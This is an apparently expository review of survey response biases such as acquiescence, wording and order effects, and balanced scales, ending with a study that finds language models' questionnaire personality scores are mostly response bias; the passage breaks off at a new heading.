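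The same replication settled a puzzle about education. Hill and Roberts had first reported more acquiescence among less educated people, as earlier research had. But the survey company had coded a missing education level as −3105 for 14 respondents, and in a 2025 correction Hill and Roberts reported that, with this fixed, more educated people acquiesced more. Cruz and colleagues found no relationship on the better panel. They concluded that some careless respondents on the original platform had falsely claimed postgraduate degrees. Screening with attention checks reduced the reversed relationship but did not quite eliminate it, even among people who passed every check.

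An index built from many conspiracy theories would keep the pull towards True at full size if True always meant belief.

### "Forbid" and "not allow"

The best-known wording experiment produced the opposite of acquiescence. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported asking half of a sample whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should allow them. *Positive vs. Negative* (Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, 2016) reports that, leaving aside people with no opinion, 54 percent said yes to forbidding the speeches, while 25 percent said yes to allowing them and 75 percent said no. The yes answers total 79 percent, so at least 21 percent of people would have said no to both questions.

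Whether those people contradicted themselves depends on what the words mean. A city with no rule about street music has not forbidden it, but has not given permission for it either. Someone who doesn't care about street music might reasonably say no when asked whether the city should forbid it, and also when asked whether the city should allow it. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing*, proposed that such indifferent respondents produce the whole asymmetry, and supported the idea with four experiments on 1,008 German adults.

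Another possibility is that "forbid" sounds harsher, so people need a stronger objection before they agree to it. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* attributes a version of this idea to Chessa and Holleman, who suggested that people look for extra arguments before committing to a ban. In two experiments, on environmental issues and on ethnic groups, Holleman found that both kinds of question measure the same attitude but that people express it differently on the answer scale (*The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, 1999). On this reading, many of Rugg's 21 percent were mildly opposed to the speeches rather than indifferent.

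Counterbalancing with opposite forms cancels a pull towards Yes only if yes to one form means no to the other, and on both readings it does not. The average of 54 and 75 percent is 64.5, which looks like an estimate of opposition with the wording effect removed. If the indifference account is right, and nobody would have said yes to both questions, then 54 percent were opposed, 25 percent were in favour and 21 percent had no preference. The average wrongly counts half of the indifferent people as opposed. If the threshold account is right, 64.5 percent is the answer to a question somewhere between a mild one and a harsh one.

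Most later experiments found the same asymmetry, but some found none and some found the reverse. Holleman's meta-analysis, *Wording Effects in Survey Research*, pooled all the forbid/allow research since 1940 and found a fairly large average effect with huge variation around it.

Holleman and colleagues ran a much larger test during the 2014 municipal elections in the Dutch city of Utrecht. They varied the wording of 16 of the 30 statements on a website that compares voters' opinions with those of the parties. For example, some of the site's 31,112 users read that the most polluting cars should be "allowed" in the city centre, and others that they should be "banned". On a five-point scale, words such as "ban" made users look .05 points more favourable to the thing in question on average, and the word "not" made them look .02 points more favourable. The effect of "ban" and similar words was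 clearest among users with little education and little interest in politics, and close to zero among the most politically sophisticated.

Words like "ban" have a tiny average effect, but individual effects are large in both directions. The researchers estimate that 80 percent of them lie between −.59 and +.69 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about .5. Averaging over 25 statements of the same form would reduce this to .1 if the effects were independent. The common shift of .05 would remain, and it may be far larger for yes/no questions like Rugg's.

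### Lists on cards and lists read aloud

The order of the options can matter as much as the wording. In the 1984 General Social Survey, an academic survey of US adults, interviewers showed people a card with 13 qualities of a child and asked which three were the most desirable. About two thirds saw the standard list and the others saw it in reverse. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, compared the answers:

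| Quality | Place in the standard list | Chosen, standard order | Chosen, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good manners | 1 | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Tries hard to succeed | 2 | 19.1% | 14.6% |
| Honest | 3 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Good sense and judgment | 5 | 38.6% | 40.8% |
| Considerate of others | 11 | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Interested in how and why things happen | 12 | 17.9% | 24.9% |
| Good student | 13 | 6.5% | 16.4% |

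All six qualities at the ends of the list were chosen more often when they appeared near the top, by 11.6 points on average. Good manners fell from fifth place to eleventh when the list was reversed. Assignment to the two orders wasn't purely random, since people who saw the standard order were better educated, but Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

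When interviewers read the options aloud, the last option has the advantage. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys between 1995 and 2000. Each question offered two options, such as unemployment or crime as the more important problem, and half of the respondents heard them in the opposite order. An option gained an average of 2.19 percentage points from coming last. The gain was statistically significant in 19.2 percent of the experiments, while 1.8 percent showed a significant advantage for the first option.

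A single experiment would rarely detect the typical effect of two points. These experiments had 853 respondents on average, which gives the difference between two halves a margin of error of about seven points. Averaging 548 experiments makes the effect easy to detect, but it also hides variation between questions. People within one experiment may differ too. If some respondents favour the first option and equally many favour the last, the split ballot shows no effect.

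If a telephone survey always put the left-wing answer last, adding questions would not reduce the last-option effect and might increase it. In the Gallup experiments, the effect grew by about .03 points with each earlier question, so fifty more questions would add about 1.5 points. Holbrook and colleagues found no such growth in surveys with at most twenty earlier questions.

If each question lists its options in its own random order, the effect of an option's position sometimes favours the left-wing answer and sometimes works against it, so it behaves like random error and shrinks as more questions are averaged. Krosnick and Alwin similarly argue that, for a single question, shuffling the options for each respondent turns the order effect into unreliability but still leaves each person's answer distorted. Shuffling does balance the percentages for the whole sample, which is why Holbrook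 and colleagues urge polling organisations to rotate their options routinely.

The child-quality experiment also suggests why an order effect may do little harm to a scale. Researchers use the 13 qualities to measure whether people value independence or obedience in children. Krosnick and Alwin found that each quality reflected this contrast equally well in both orders, and that placing a quality early mostly added variation unrelated to the contrast. Qualities of both kinds appeared throughout the list, so a preference for those near the top did not consistently favour either kind. Correlations were less stable. The correlation between income and valuing independence was .27 in the standard order and .46 in the reversed one, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

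### Explanations and their predictions

A leading explanation of these effects is *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an acceptable option instead of searching for the best one. To answer a question well, a respondent has to interpret it, search memory, form a judgment and match that judgment to an option. Krosnick theorizes that people cut these steps short when the question is hard or they lack the skill or motivation.

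Other explanations emphasise politeness, memory or the way people look for reasons. They make different predictions:

| Explanation | Agree/disagree statement | List on a card | List read aloud | Strongest effects among |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Agreeing is an easy answer | First acceptable option gains | Last option gains | People with less skill or motivation |
| Deference to the researcher | People go along with the statement | No effect | No effect | People who see the researcher as an authority |
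| Memory limits | No effect | No effect | Last option gains; in long lists the first may too | People with weaker memories |
| Confirming search for reasons | Reasons to agree come to mind first | First option gains | Last option gains | People who stop searching early |

Memory limits cannot explain the results from the card, because respondents could reread all 13 qualities. They probably do not explain the Gallup results either, since most people can remember two short options. Memory limits may contribute when the options are long. The last-option effect was about 1.9 points larger when each option was a full sentence than when it was a single word, but satisficing would explain this difference equally well.

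The advantage switches from the first option to the last because people tend to test an option by looking for reasons to choose it. The option they think about most therefore has an advantage. When respondents read the options on a card, that is usually the first, because thoughts about it crowd out thoughts about later ones. On the telephone, hearing the second option interrupts any thinking about the first, and respondents can then dwell on the second. Krosnick treats this confirming search as part of satisficing, but it could also affect someone who is trying hard.

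Holbrook and colleagues tested this account by comparing types of question. People who hear a question beginning "Which of the following" know to wait for the options. But "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" seems complete after its first sentence, so some people may form an answer before they hear any options. The last-option effect was about 1.5 points smaller for questions of this kind. Interviewers also paused slightly longer after such an opening sentence (.38 seconds) than before the word "or" in other questions (.32 seconds), though the recordings covered only two questions. The researchers caution that the smaller effect may not mean better answers, because pulls towards the first and last options may have cancelled each other out.

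The evidence on education supports satisficing as an explanation for response-order effects. In the Gallup experiments, the last option gained 2.9 points among people who had not finished high school, 2.6 among those who had, and 0.6 among people with at least some college education. Difficult wording also had much more effect on the two less educated groups. In the card experiment, the advantage of early options was generally larger among people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies. The better panel in the replication by Cruz and colleagues showed no such pattern for acquiescence. Payments did not remove acquiescence bias in Hill and Roberts's surveys, which also counts somewhat against low effort as the explanation, although money can't help people who don't know the answer.

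Deference is the narrowest explanation, since neither option in a balanced list is the researcher's own assertion. It also doesn't easily explain acquiescence in online surveys, which have no interviewer to please. Cruz and colleagues tested one version, in which educated people half remember a news story and trust the researcher on the details. They expected the effect to fade for recent, famous stories, so they asked about the false rumour that immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. On the better panel, the two forms gave similar results at every level of education. On the original platform, they differed by nearly 25 points, but only among people who claimed a postgraduate degree. Political knowledge was unrelated to acquiescence, which also counts against this version of deference.

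## Studies that ask the same people in several forms

Researchers ask the same people about several topics in several forms to find out how much of the difference between people's scores comes from the question's form, which a split-ballot experiment can't show. If answers on two unrelated topics are correlated only when both questions use the same form, the form is probably the reason.

### Traits and methods in one table

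Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned this idea into a standard procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They treat every test as a combination of a trait, which the test is supposed to measure, and a method, which could also be used to measure something else. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

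In this invented example, a survey asks people about taxes and immigration. It asks about each topic once with an agree/disagree statement and once with a rating from 0 to 10.

| | Taxes, agree/disagree | Immigration, agree/disagree | Taxes, rating | Immigration, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes, agree/disagree | (.75) | | | |
| Immigration, agree/disagree | .27 | (.75) | | |
| Taxes, rating | .60 | .12 | (.75) | |
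| Immigration, rating | .12 | .60 | .27 | (.75) |

The figures in brackets are the correlations between a question and an exact repeat of it. The two questions about taxes correlate at .60 despite their different forms, so they seem to measure the same thing. Questions on different topics correlate at .12 when their forms differ and at .27 when their forms match, a difference of .15 that indicates a method effect.

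Campbell and Fiske would want the .60 to be well above zero and higher than both the .12 and the .27. They would also want the correlations among traits to follow the same pattern whatever the method, and checking this takes at least three traits.

If the two methods share no error, the figures in the table mean that 60 percent of the variance in a single answer comes from the trait and 15 percent from the method. The other 25 percent is random error, which is why answers to the same question asked twice correlate at only .75.

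In real data, scores from the same method often correlated more strongly than scores for the same trait from different methods. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from 1934 in which schoolchildren's ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, while the courtesy ratings correlated at .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In another study, interview scores for people's attitudes to their fathers and their bosses correlated at .64, but the interview score for attitude to the boss correlated at −.10 with a checklist score for the same attitude. Without the checklist, the correlation of .64 would have looked like evidence of a general attitude to authority.

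This design works only to the extent that the methods it compares differ. Suppose a third of the method variance in the invented example came from a habit that affects both forms. The correlations between different forms would rise by .05, from .12 to .17 and from .60 to .65. A researcher would then credit 65 percent of the variance to the trait and only 10 percent to the method.

### From correlations to shares of variance

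Researchers now usually estimate these shares with a *factor model*, which explains the correlations among many answers by a few unobserved quantities called factors. In a common version, Y is the observed answer, T is its repeatable part, F is the trait, M is the method effect and e is random error:

Y = rT + e

T = vF + mM

When all the variables except e are scaled to a variance of one, reliability (r²) is the share of the answer's variance that would repeat. Validity (v²) is the share of that repeatable variance that comes from the trait, and the rest (m²) comes from the method. The trait's share of the answer's total variance is r² × v². In the invented example, reliability is .75 and validity is .80, so the trait's share is .60.

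Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out that the version of these models closest to Campbell and Fiske's idea, in which traits can correlate with one another and so can methods, often gives no solution or an impossible one, such as a negative variance. This happens even with data simulated to fit the model. Analysts therefore add restrictions, but experts disagree about which are best. A common one is to assume that the methods are uncorrelated, so the model attributes any error they share to the trait.

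### Ten political issues in Finland

*Measurement error when surveying issue positions* (Backström, Cernat and colleagues, 2025) examines the kind of item that political scientists average, and finds that the trait had the largest effect on answers. In April 2023, just after a Finnish parliamentary election, the researchers asked members of an online panel to rate ten policy proposals as good or bad. The topics included taxes, refugees and the European Union.

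The researchers used a *crossed design*, an experiment that includes every combination of two or more features of the question. The rating scale had either 5 or 11 points, and either the good end or the bad end came first, which made four forms. Each of the 3,175 people in the analysis rated all ten proposals twice, in two different forms, an average of 9.6 days apart. The researchers randomly assigned which two forms each person saw and in which order.

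The factor model divided each answer into the person's position on the issue, an effect of the scale's length, an effect of its direction and random error. On average, the person's position accounted for about 76 percent of the variance and random error for 23 percent. The effects of length and direction, which the researchers call method and acquiescence, together accounted for about 0.7 percent.

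The 5-point scale did slightly better than the 11-point one, with a trait share of 78 percent against 75. It had less random error (21 percent against 24) and a smaller method effect (0.2 percent against 1.2). The 5-point scale also had a verbal label for every point, while the 11-point scale had labels only at the two ends, so the number of points may not fully explain the difference. The topic mattered more than the scale, with a trait share above 80 percent for four of the proposals and below 70 percent for the ones about corporations and digitalisation.

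By these figures, averaging can remove most of the error. If K items all measure the same position, random error in their average falls to 23/K while the shared error stays at 0.7. The two are equal when K is 23/0.7, or about 33. Few surveys ask 33 questions about one subject, so random error would exceed shared error in almost any scale that a researcher is likely to build. Ten items would raise the trait's share from .76 to .96, and an unlimited number would raise it only to .99.

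The study's measure of acquiescence is weak. Backström and colleagues compared scales that began with the good end to scales that began with the bad end, on the theory that agreeing is easier when the positive answer comes first. That comparison measures something closer to a response-order effect. Someone who approves of everything would call every proposal good wherever the word "good" stood. The researchers never reversed a proposal, so their design can't distinguish this habit from real support for all ten, and their model includes it in the trait. Where the direction of the scale affected the average answer, people were less likely to pick the positive end when it came first, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

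A modest amount of hidden acquiescence would change the conclusion. Suppose that 5 of the 76 points came from a habit of approving of proposals in general. If all the proposals in a scale leaned the same way, the shared error would be 5.7 percent, and averaging only four items would reduce random error to that level. The trait's share of the average could never exceed .93. The data neither show nor rule out a habit this strong.

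The respondents were also unusually willing to take part, since the analysis included only people who had answered both waves. They were older, better educated and more interested in politics than the panel members it left out. Backström and colleagues checked whether the results varied with interest in politics. Among people who were very interested, the trait's share was 78 percent and the acquiescence effect was 0.3 percent. Among everyone else, the figures were 76 percent and 1 percent. This is mildly reassuring, but the second group included people who were "fairly interested", so the comparison is weak evidence about people who don't care about politics at all.

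### Larger method effects in the European Social Survey

Shared error looks far more serious in the European Social Survey, which interviews random samples of the public in their homes. *Measurement quality of 67 common social sciences questions across countries and languages* (Poses, Revilla and colleagues, 2021) analyses 28 experiments from the survey's first seven rounds, covering 34 countries. In each experiment, people answered a few questions on one topic in the main interview, then answered them again, often about an hour later and usually on a different response scale.

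The average reliability was .74 and the average validity .88. Multiplying them gives a trait share of .65. Random error therefore accounted for about 26 percent of the variance and method effects for about 9 percent. The table treats these averages as if they described a single scale in which all the items measure one position and share the whole method effect:

| | Finnish panel | European Social Survey |
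|---|---|---|
| Trait, single item | 76% | 65% |
| Random error, single item | 23% | 26% |
| Shared error, single item | 0.7% | 9% |
| Items at which the two errors are equal | 33 | 3 |
| Trait's share, average of ten items | .96 | .85 |
| Trait's share, no limit on items | .99 | .88 |

Random error is about the same in both studies, but the shared error is about thirteen times as large in the European data.

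Backström and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in the European survey that found higher method effects, of .36 to .50. If these are values of m in the factor model, squaring them gives 13 to 25 percent of the repeatable variance, compared with an average of 12 percent in the results of Poses and colleagues.

The choice of methods probably explains part of the gap between the two studies, though they differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. The four Finnish forms all asked whether the same proposal was good or bad, on the same kind of web page, and any error they all shared was counted as part of the trait. The European experiments often changed more about the response scale, so they were more likely to reveal its effects. The questions in each European experiment were also close in topic, which may have encouraged people to answer them in the same way.

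The average hides large differences between questions. Poses and colleagues found a trait share of .88 for a question about trust in the police, but .25 for one about whether doctors keep the whole truth from patients. For a question similar to the Finnish ones, about whether governments should reduce differences in income, it was .58 in one round and .62 in another. Longer scales are sometimes better, although the Finnish results might suggest otherwise. In *Measuring satisfaction with democracy*, measurement error explained 16 percent of the variance on an 11-point scale and 54 percent on a 4-point scale.

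### The dispute over response styles

Psychologists argued about the size of shared error long before language models existed. A *response style* is a consistent way of answering that doesn't depend on what an item says. In 1960 Arthur Couch and Kenneth Keniston added up people's agreement with a large and varied set of statements. They argued that "yeasayers" and "naysayers" have different personalities, which would make acquiescence a trait. Campbell and Fiske had already noted that a response habit one tester wants to exclude may be the trait another wants to measure.

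Factor analyses seemed to support the idea that response styles matter. *Response Style and Content Measures From Personality Inventories* reports three large factors in an analysis of 22 questionnaire scores, and attributes two of them to the response styles of acquiescence and giving socially desirable answers.

Leonard Rorer rejected this view in a 1965 article called "The Great Response-Style Myth". If some people were yeasayers, different measures of acquiescence should pick out the same people, but the measures he reviewed barely correlated with one another.

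The two sides also had evidence from different questionnaires. The items on the F-scale, published in 1950 to measure authoritarian attitudes, were all sweeping opinions and all forward-keyed. Researchers wrote reversed versions of the items and gave people both. The original and reversed scales correlated at only .20, as Schmitt and Stuits recount in *Factors Defined by Negatively Keyed Items*. Similar tests on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical questionnaire, found high correlations between the original and reversed versions.

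The keying model shows how bad .20 would be. With random error left out, the correlation between a forward-keyed scale and its recoded reversal is

[Var(θ) − Var(b)] / [Var(θ) + Var(b)]

This equals .20 when the *response-bias share* is 40 percent. The response-bias share is the fraction of the stable variance between respondents that comes from response bias rather than the trait. The 40 percent is only a rough guide, because random error and reversals that aren't true opposites also lower the correlation. For example, someone might sincerely agree both that children need strict discipline and that they need freedom to make their own mistakes.

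*Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias*, an article in *Psychological Bulletin*, offered a way to reconcile the findings. It concluded that response bias was a major factor in authoritarianism scales but not in the MMPI, and interpreted the bias as something people fall back on when they are uncertain. Ambiguous statements leave more people uncertain, and scoring all the items in one direction lets the resulting bias accumulate. Messick (1966), in *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, likewise traced the original idea to differences in how readily people agree with items they don't know how to answer.

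Test conditions also affect acquiescence. Schmitt and Stults describe a 1967 experiment that varied how quickly people had to answer personality items. Under time pressure, acquiescence was the largest factor, and it separated items keyed "true" from items keyed "false" almost completely. With less pressure, it was only the sixth largest.

Balanced scales, in which half the items are reversed, allowed a more direct test of whether people have a habit of agreeing. If researchers average the answers without recoding them, the trait cancels out instead of the bias, and the average measures only how much a person agrees. These scores had significant internal reliability, meaning that people who agreed unusually often with some items also tended to do so with others. This was true even of scales that weren't particularly ambiguous.

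Acquiescence is real, although Rorer had good reason to doubt that it dominates every questionnaire. Balanced scales did not settle its typical size because the size varies with the questions. A vague attitude scale whose items all point the same way can have a great deal of it, while a clear question about the respondent's own life can have very little.

### Balanced scales and random intercepts

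Balancing a scale keeps the bias out of the average score, but researchers need a statistical model to estimate the size of the bias, to assess how well each item measures the trait, or to handle a scale that isn't balanced.

The usual choice comes from *Random intercept item factor analysis* (2006). An ordinary factor model gives each item an intercept, which is the answer expected from someone with an average trait score, and assumes that it is the same for everyone. The random-intercept model lets each person have their own upward or downward shift:

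x = a + c + λθ + ε

Here a is the item's ordinary intercept and λ is its *loading*, the strength and direction of its link to the trait θ. The shift c is the same for all of one person's answers but varies from person to person, so it corresponds to the response bias b in the keying model. The researcher does not recode the answers, so λ is positive for forward-keyed items and negative for reverse-keyed ones.

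The reversed items make it possible to estimate the bias. Suppose that every answer has a variance of 1, that two forward-keyed items correlate at .45, and that a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item correlate at −.25. If all loadings are equally strong, then

Var(θ) + Var(c) = .45

−Var(θ) + Var(c) = −.25

Adding the equations gives a bias variance of .10, which leaves .35 for the trait. The response-bias share is .10/.45, or 22 percent. With only forward-keyed items, the researcher would have only the first equation and could not divide the .45 between trait and bias.

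*Recovering Substantive Factor Loadings in the Presence of Acquiescence Bias* compares three approaches to balanced scales. One includes an acquiescence factor with equal loadings on all items, as in the random-intercept model. Another subtracts each person's average from their answers before the analysis, and the third is a factor analysis that lets the bias affect some items more than others.

*Acquiescence Bias* explains that separating the bias from the trait also requires assuming that the two are unrelated. This assumption can fail in ordinary situations. Schmitt and Stuits describe a student who thinks a teacher is above average, reads a few items on the evaluation form and then marks 4 out of 5 on all of them, including the criticisms. A student with a low opinion of the teacher might mark 2 throughout, so the direction of each student's error depends on their opinion of the teacher.

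On a balanced scale, both of these students would score 3, the midpoint, and the scale would not distinguish them. A scale with only forward-keyed items would have scored both correctly. Reversed items protect against people who agree with anything, but they distort the scores of people who have a real opinion and don't notice the reversal.

The way an item is reversed also affects which response tendencies cancel. Schmitt and Stuits distinguish a tendency to agree with every statement from a tendency to accept every description of oneself. Someone with the first tendency agrees with "I am happy", "I am sad" and "I am not happy". Someone with the second agrees with the first two but rejects the third, because it denies a description. Pairing "I am happy" with "I am sad" therefore cancels both tendencies, while pairing it with "I am not happy" cancels the first but does not reduce the second.

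### When reversed items share an error of their own

The main objection to balanced scales is that reversed items may introduce a method effect of their own. The standard case is the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, which has five positive items, such as "I take a positive attitude toward myself", and five negative ones, such as "All in all, I am inclined to feel that I am a failure". Rosenberg designed the ten items to measure one thing. But *Using Constrained Factor Mixture Analysis to Validate Mixed-Worded Psychological Scales* recounts that early factor analyses split them into a positive group and a negative group, and that researchers have tried to work out what the split means in hundreds of studies over more than 50 years.

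Thinking well of oneself and thinking badly of oneself may be partly separate attitudes. Someone can be proud of their work and still feel like a failure at times. Or the split may come from the wording, for example because some people misread negative items or dislike agreeing with them.

Schmitt and Stuits showed that a small share of careless respondents can create such a split. They simulated 400 people answering 30 items, using correlations from three real datasets, one of which included the ten Rosenberg items. They picked 4, 8 or 12 items at random to be negative, so these items had nothing in common except their direction. They then made some of the simulated people careless, meaning that they ignored the direction of the items. With 5 percent careless respondents, the negative items remained scattered across the factors. With 10 percent, a clear negative factor appeared in all three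 datasets.

The simulation shows that carelessness alone can produce a negative factor, but not that it produced the one in Rosenberg's scale. A separate factor for the negative items is therefore weak evidence of a separate attitude. A better test is whether the factor extends to negative items about something else, such as job satisfaction. Carelessness would be expected to affect negative items throughout a questionnaire, but there is no obvious reason why a real attitude of self-criticism would. This test follows Campbell and Fiske's logic, with positive and negative wording as the two methods.

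Some researchers keep a single trait and add wording factors to the model. *Ethnic-Racial Identity and Self-Esteem as Predictors of Life Satisfaction* describes earlier work that found a general self-esteem factor, plus one factor for the positive items and one for the negative items. The study itself used two separate scores. Each had a reliability of .89, but a shared wording effect could raise reliability as easily as a real attitude could.

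Correlations with other measures are more informative, but not decisive. *Validation of Rosenberg self-esteem scale among Norwegian adolescents* found that a two-factor model fitted the answers best and correlated somewhat more strongly with life satisfaction and belief in one's own abilities. The researchers could not determine whether the split was a method effect. If the other questionnaires consisted mostly of positive statements, shared wording could have strengthened the correlations.

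A researcher who only wants a good average can partly sidestep the dispute. Suppose that acquiescence affects all items and has variance B, while a separate, unrelated pull affects only the reversed items and has variance N. If a share r of the items is reversed, the variance of the error that remains in a long scale is

(1 − 2r)²B + r²N

With no reversed items, the error variance is B, the variance of acquiescence. Reversing half the items changes it to N/4, where N is the variance of the wording effect, because that effect applies to only half of the score. A balanced scale is therefore better than a one-directional scale unless N is more than four times B. If N and B are equal, reversing 40 percent of the items is best, which leaves a fifth of the original error variance, compared with a quarter for a fully balanced scale.

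Surveys can also avoid the problem by not asking people to agree. Instead of presenting the statement "My health is good", a survey can ask how good the respondent's health is, with answers from very bad to very good. Saris, Revilla and colleagues compared the two kinds of question in an experiment that combined random assignment with the multitrait-multimethod approach, and found that answers to agree/disagree questions were of much lower quality. The direct question needs no reversed wording because it contains no statement for a yeasayer to endorse, although a response-order effect could still bias the answers.

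## Language models scored on human questionnaires

Researchers often give language models questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, and describe the scores as the model's personality or willingness to take risks. A model that agrees with statements such as "I worry about things" gets a high score for neuroticism. But it may tend to agree with any statement, so researchers need to compare these answers with its answers to reversed statements such as "I keep my cool".

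Meyer and colleagues, who set out the keying model, made this comparison for 56 language models and concluded that the models' apparent psychological profiles are largely an artifact of measurement. Forty-six of the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and the other ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI.

The main questionnaire was a 300-item inventory of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Depending on the trait, 40 to 60 percent of the items are reverse-keyed. Each model saw one item at a time, in a new conversation, with the same wording people had seen. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people. They also gave the models 24 questionnaire scales and tasks about risk-taking, which 1,507 people had completed for an earlier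 study.

### Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages

For each respondent, the researchers averaged the raw answers to the forward-keyed items and, separately, those to the reverse-keyed items. They did not recode anything. In the keying model, ignoring noise, the two averages are

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

The trait θ has opposite signs in the two averages, while the response bias b has the same sign in both. If θ and b are independent, the covariance of the averages across respondents is therefore

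Cov(F, R) = Var(b) − Var(θ)

Suppose two people have no response bias, and their true positions on a five-point scale are 2 and 4. Their forward-keyed averages (F) are 2 and 4, and their reverse-keyed averages (R) are 4 and 2. Suppose also that two models both have a true position of 3 but have biases of −1 and +1. The first model averages 2 on both kinds of item, and the second averages 4 on both. Across many respondents, the correlation between F and R is negative if respondents differ more in the trait than in bias, and positive if they differ more in bias.

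People and models fell on opposite sides of zero for every trait:

| Trait | 20,993 people | 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.73 | +.73 | +.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −.74 | +.64 | +.57 |
| Extraversion | −.75 | +.81 | +.74 |
| Agreeableness | −.69 | +.61 | +.55 |
| Neuroticism | −.82 | +.68 | +.59 |

The last column leaves out five models that gave the same answer to all 300 items. They are the most extreme cases of response bias, but the correlations stay clearly positive without them.

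The correlation also gives the response-bias share. With enough items to make noise negligible, its formula is the one for the F-scale and its reversed version, with the opposite sign because the researchers did not recode these answers:

ρ = [Var(b) − Var(θ)] / [Var(b) + Var(θ)]

Adding one to both sides and halving gives

(1 + ρ)/2 = Var(b) / [Var(θ) + Var(b)]

For neuroticism, the correlation of −.82 in people means that response bias accounts for 9 percent of the stable differences between them, while the correlation of +.68 in models means that it accounts for 84 percent. Across all five traits, the share is 9 to 16 percent in people and 81 to 90 percent in models. Any leftover noise pulls the correlations towards zero and the shares towards 50 percent, so the true gap is probably slightly larger.

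With only 56 models, the individual figures are rough. For agreeableness, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation is +.42 to +.75, which corresponds to a share between 71 and 88 percent, and even the low end is far above anything in the human data.

### Consistency without a trait

Researchers usually trust a questionnaire when answers to its items correlate, and by that standard many instruments seem to work well for language models. Meyer and colleagues compared all 29 instruments, counting each Big Five trait as one. On those with few or no reversed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at .61 on average. Cronbach's alpha was .85 to .96, which psychologists would normally accept as evidence of a coherent trait.

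On balanced instruments, the models' average inter-item correlation fell to about zero, and alpha fell as low as −.52 on one task. Alpha can turn negative when bias outweighs the trait, because recoded answers to oppositely keyed items then correlate negatively. Across the 29 instruments, the average inter-item correlation correlated with the share of reversed items at −.95 for models and −.41 for people. People were less consistent than models on one-directional instruments and more consistent on balanced ones.

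The keying model predicts this pattern. If bias makes up 85 percent of the stable differences between respondents, reversing half the items in a long scale removes about 85 percent of the covariance that made the scale look consistent. If bias makes up 12 percent, as in a typical human sample, most of the covariance remains.

The same thing happened when the models chose between gambles instead of rating themselves. Such a task is balanced if the risky gamble is sometimes option A and sometimes option B. A respondent who likes risk will switch letters to follow the risky gamble, but a model biased towards B will pick B each time. If the risky gamble were always B, that model would look like a consistent risk-taker.

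The researchers repeated the analysis in ten prompting conditions. They varied whether the model could see earlier items, whether they took its answer from generated text or from token probabilities, and whether the scale ran in its usual direction. The correlation with the share of reversed items stayed between −.83 and −.95.

Flipping the scale on every item did not help because all the items still share the same scale, so a preference for one number biases every answer in the same direction. A model that favours the number 5 seems to agree with everything if 5 means "strongly agree", and to disagree with everything if 5 means "strongly disagree". Meyer and colleagues suggest, but had not tested, flipping the scale on only half the items. This should cancel a preference for a number or a place on the scale, but not a preference for the word "agree", which would keep its meaning wherever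 it appeared.

A model's measured personality depends on which items the questionnaire includes. A model with a half-point bias toward agreement looks a full point more neurotic on the forward-keyed items than on the reverse-keyed ones, so a researcher could shift its profile by choosing the items.

### Size, negation and direction

Model size explained little of the bias. Among the 46 open-weight models, which had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the correlation between parameter count and the magnitude of the bias ranged from −.14 to −.25 across the five traits. None of these correlations was statistically significant, but with 46 models a correlation has to reach about −.29 to be significant. Since all five were negative, it is quite possible that larger models are modestly less biased.

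The ten proprietary models did better. Their typical bias was about the same as the typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as large on openness and extraversion. Because random error inflates the estimated bias of any one person, Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with the average of all the people. Across the instruments with both kinds of item, the bias was .09 for that average, .23 for the proprietary models and .48 for the open-weight models. This standard is demanding because averaging cancels people's real biases in opposite directions as well as their random errors.

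Misread negations were another possible cause, but they cannot be the main one. Language models handle words like "not" unreliably, and reversed items often contain them, but leaving out the reversed items with a negation changed the correlations in the models by between −.03 and +.08.

A general tendency to agree, the subject of *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), doesn't fit the results well either. Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. If training had made them all tend to agree, they should lean the same way. Some models may well have this tendency, but it can't account for the ones that lean towards disagreement. Each model's lean was fairly stable within one questionnaire, so it was not simply noise, though it was less stable between questionnaires and tasks. Its cause is still unclear.

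### How to read a share of 81 to 90 percent

A high response-bias share can mean that respondents differ a lot in bias or that they differ little in the trait. Suppose bias has a standard deviation of 0.3 points among both people and models. If the trait has a standard deviation of 0.8 among people and 0.15 among models, the share is 12 percent for people and 80 percent for models, although bias varies equally in both groups.

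Both causes seem to contribute in the study. The models' estimated bias varied widely, and the models clustered near the midpoint of every trait. The 85 percent share describes only differences between respondents, so it does not mean that 85 percent of any one model's answers is bias.

Models may differ little in the trait because the questions don't suit them. An item such as "I like to go to parties" makes sense only for someone with a body and a social life. The study also treated each model as one respondent with its default persona. It included only models tuned to follow instructions, and this tuning might make models more alike. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether language models lack stable dispositions or whether human questionnaires are the wrong way to find them.

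The researchers also set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer every time. A slight bias towards one option could then determine the answer to every item on which the model was nearly undecided. But they think random sampling is unlikely to change results of this size very much.

### Models that answer as particular people

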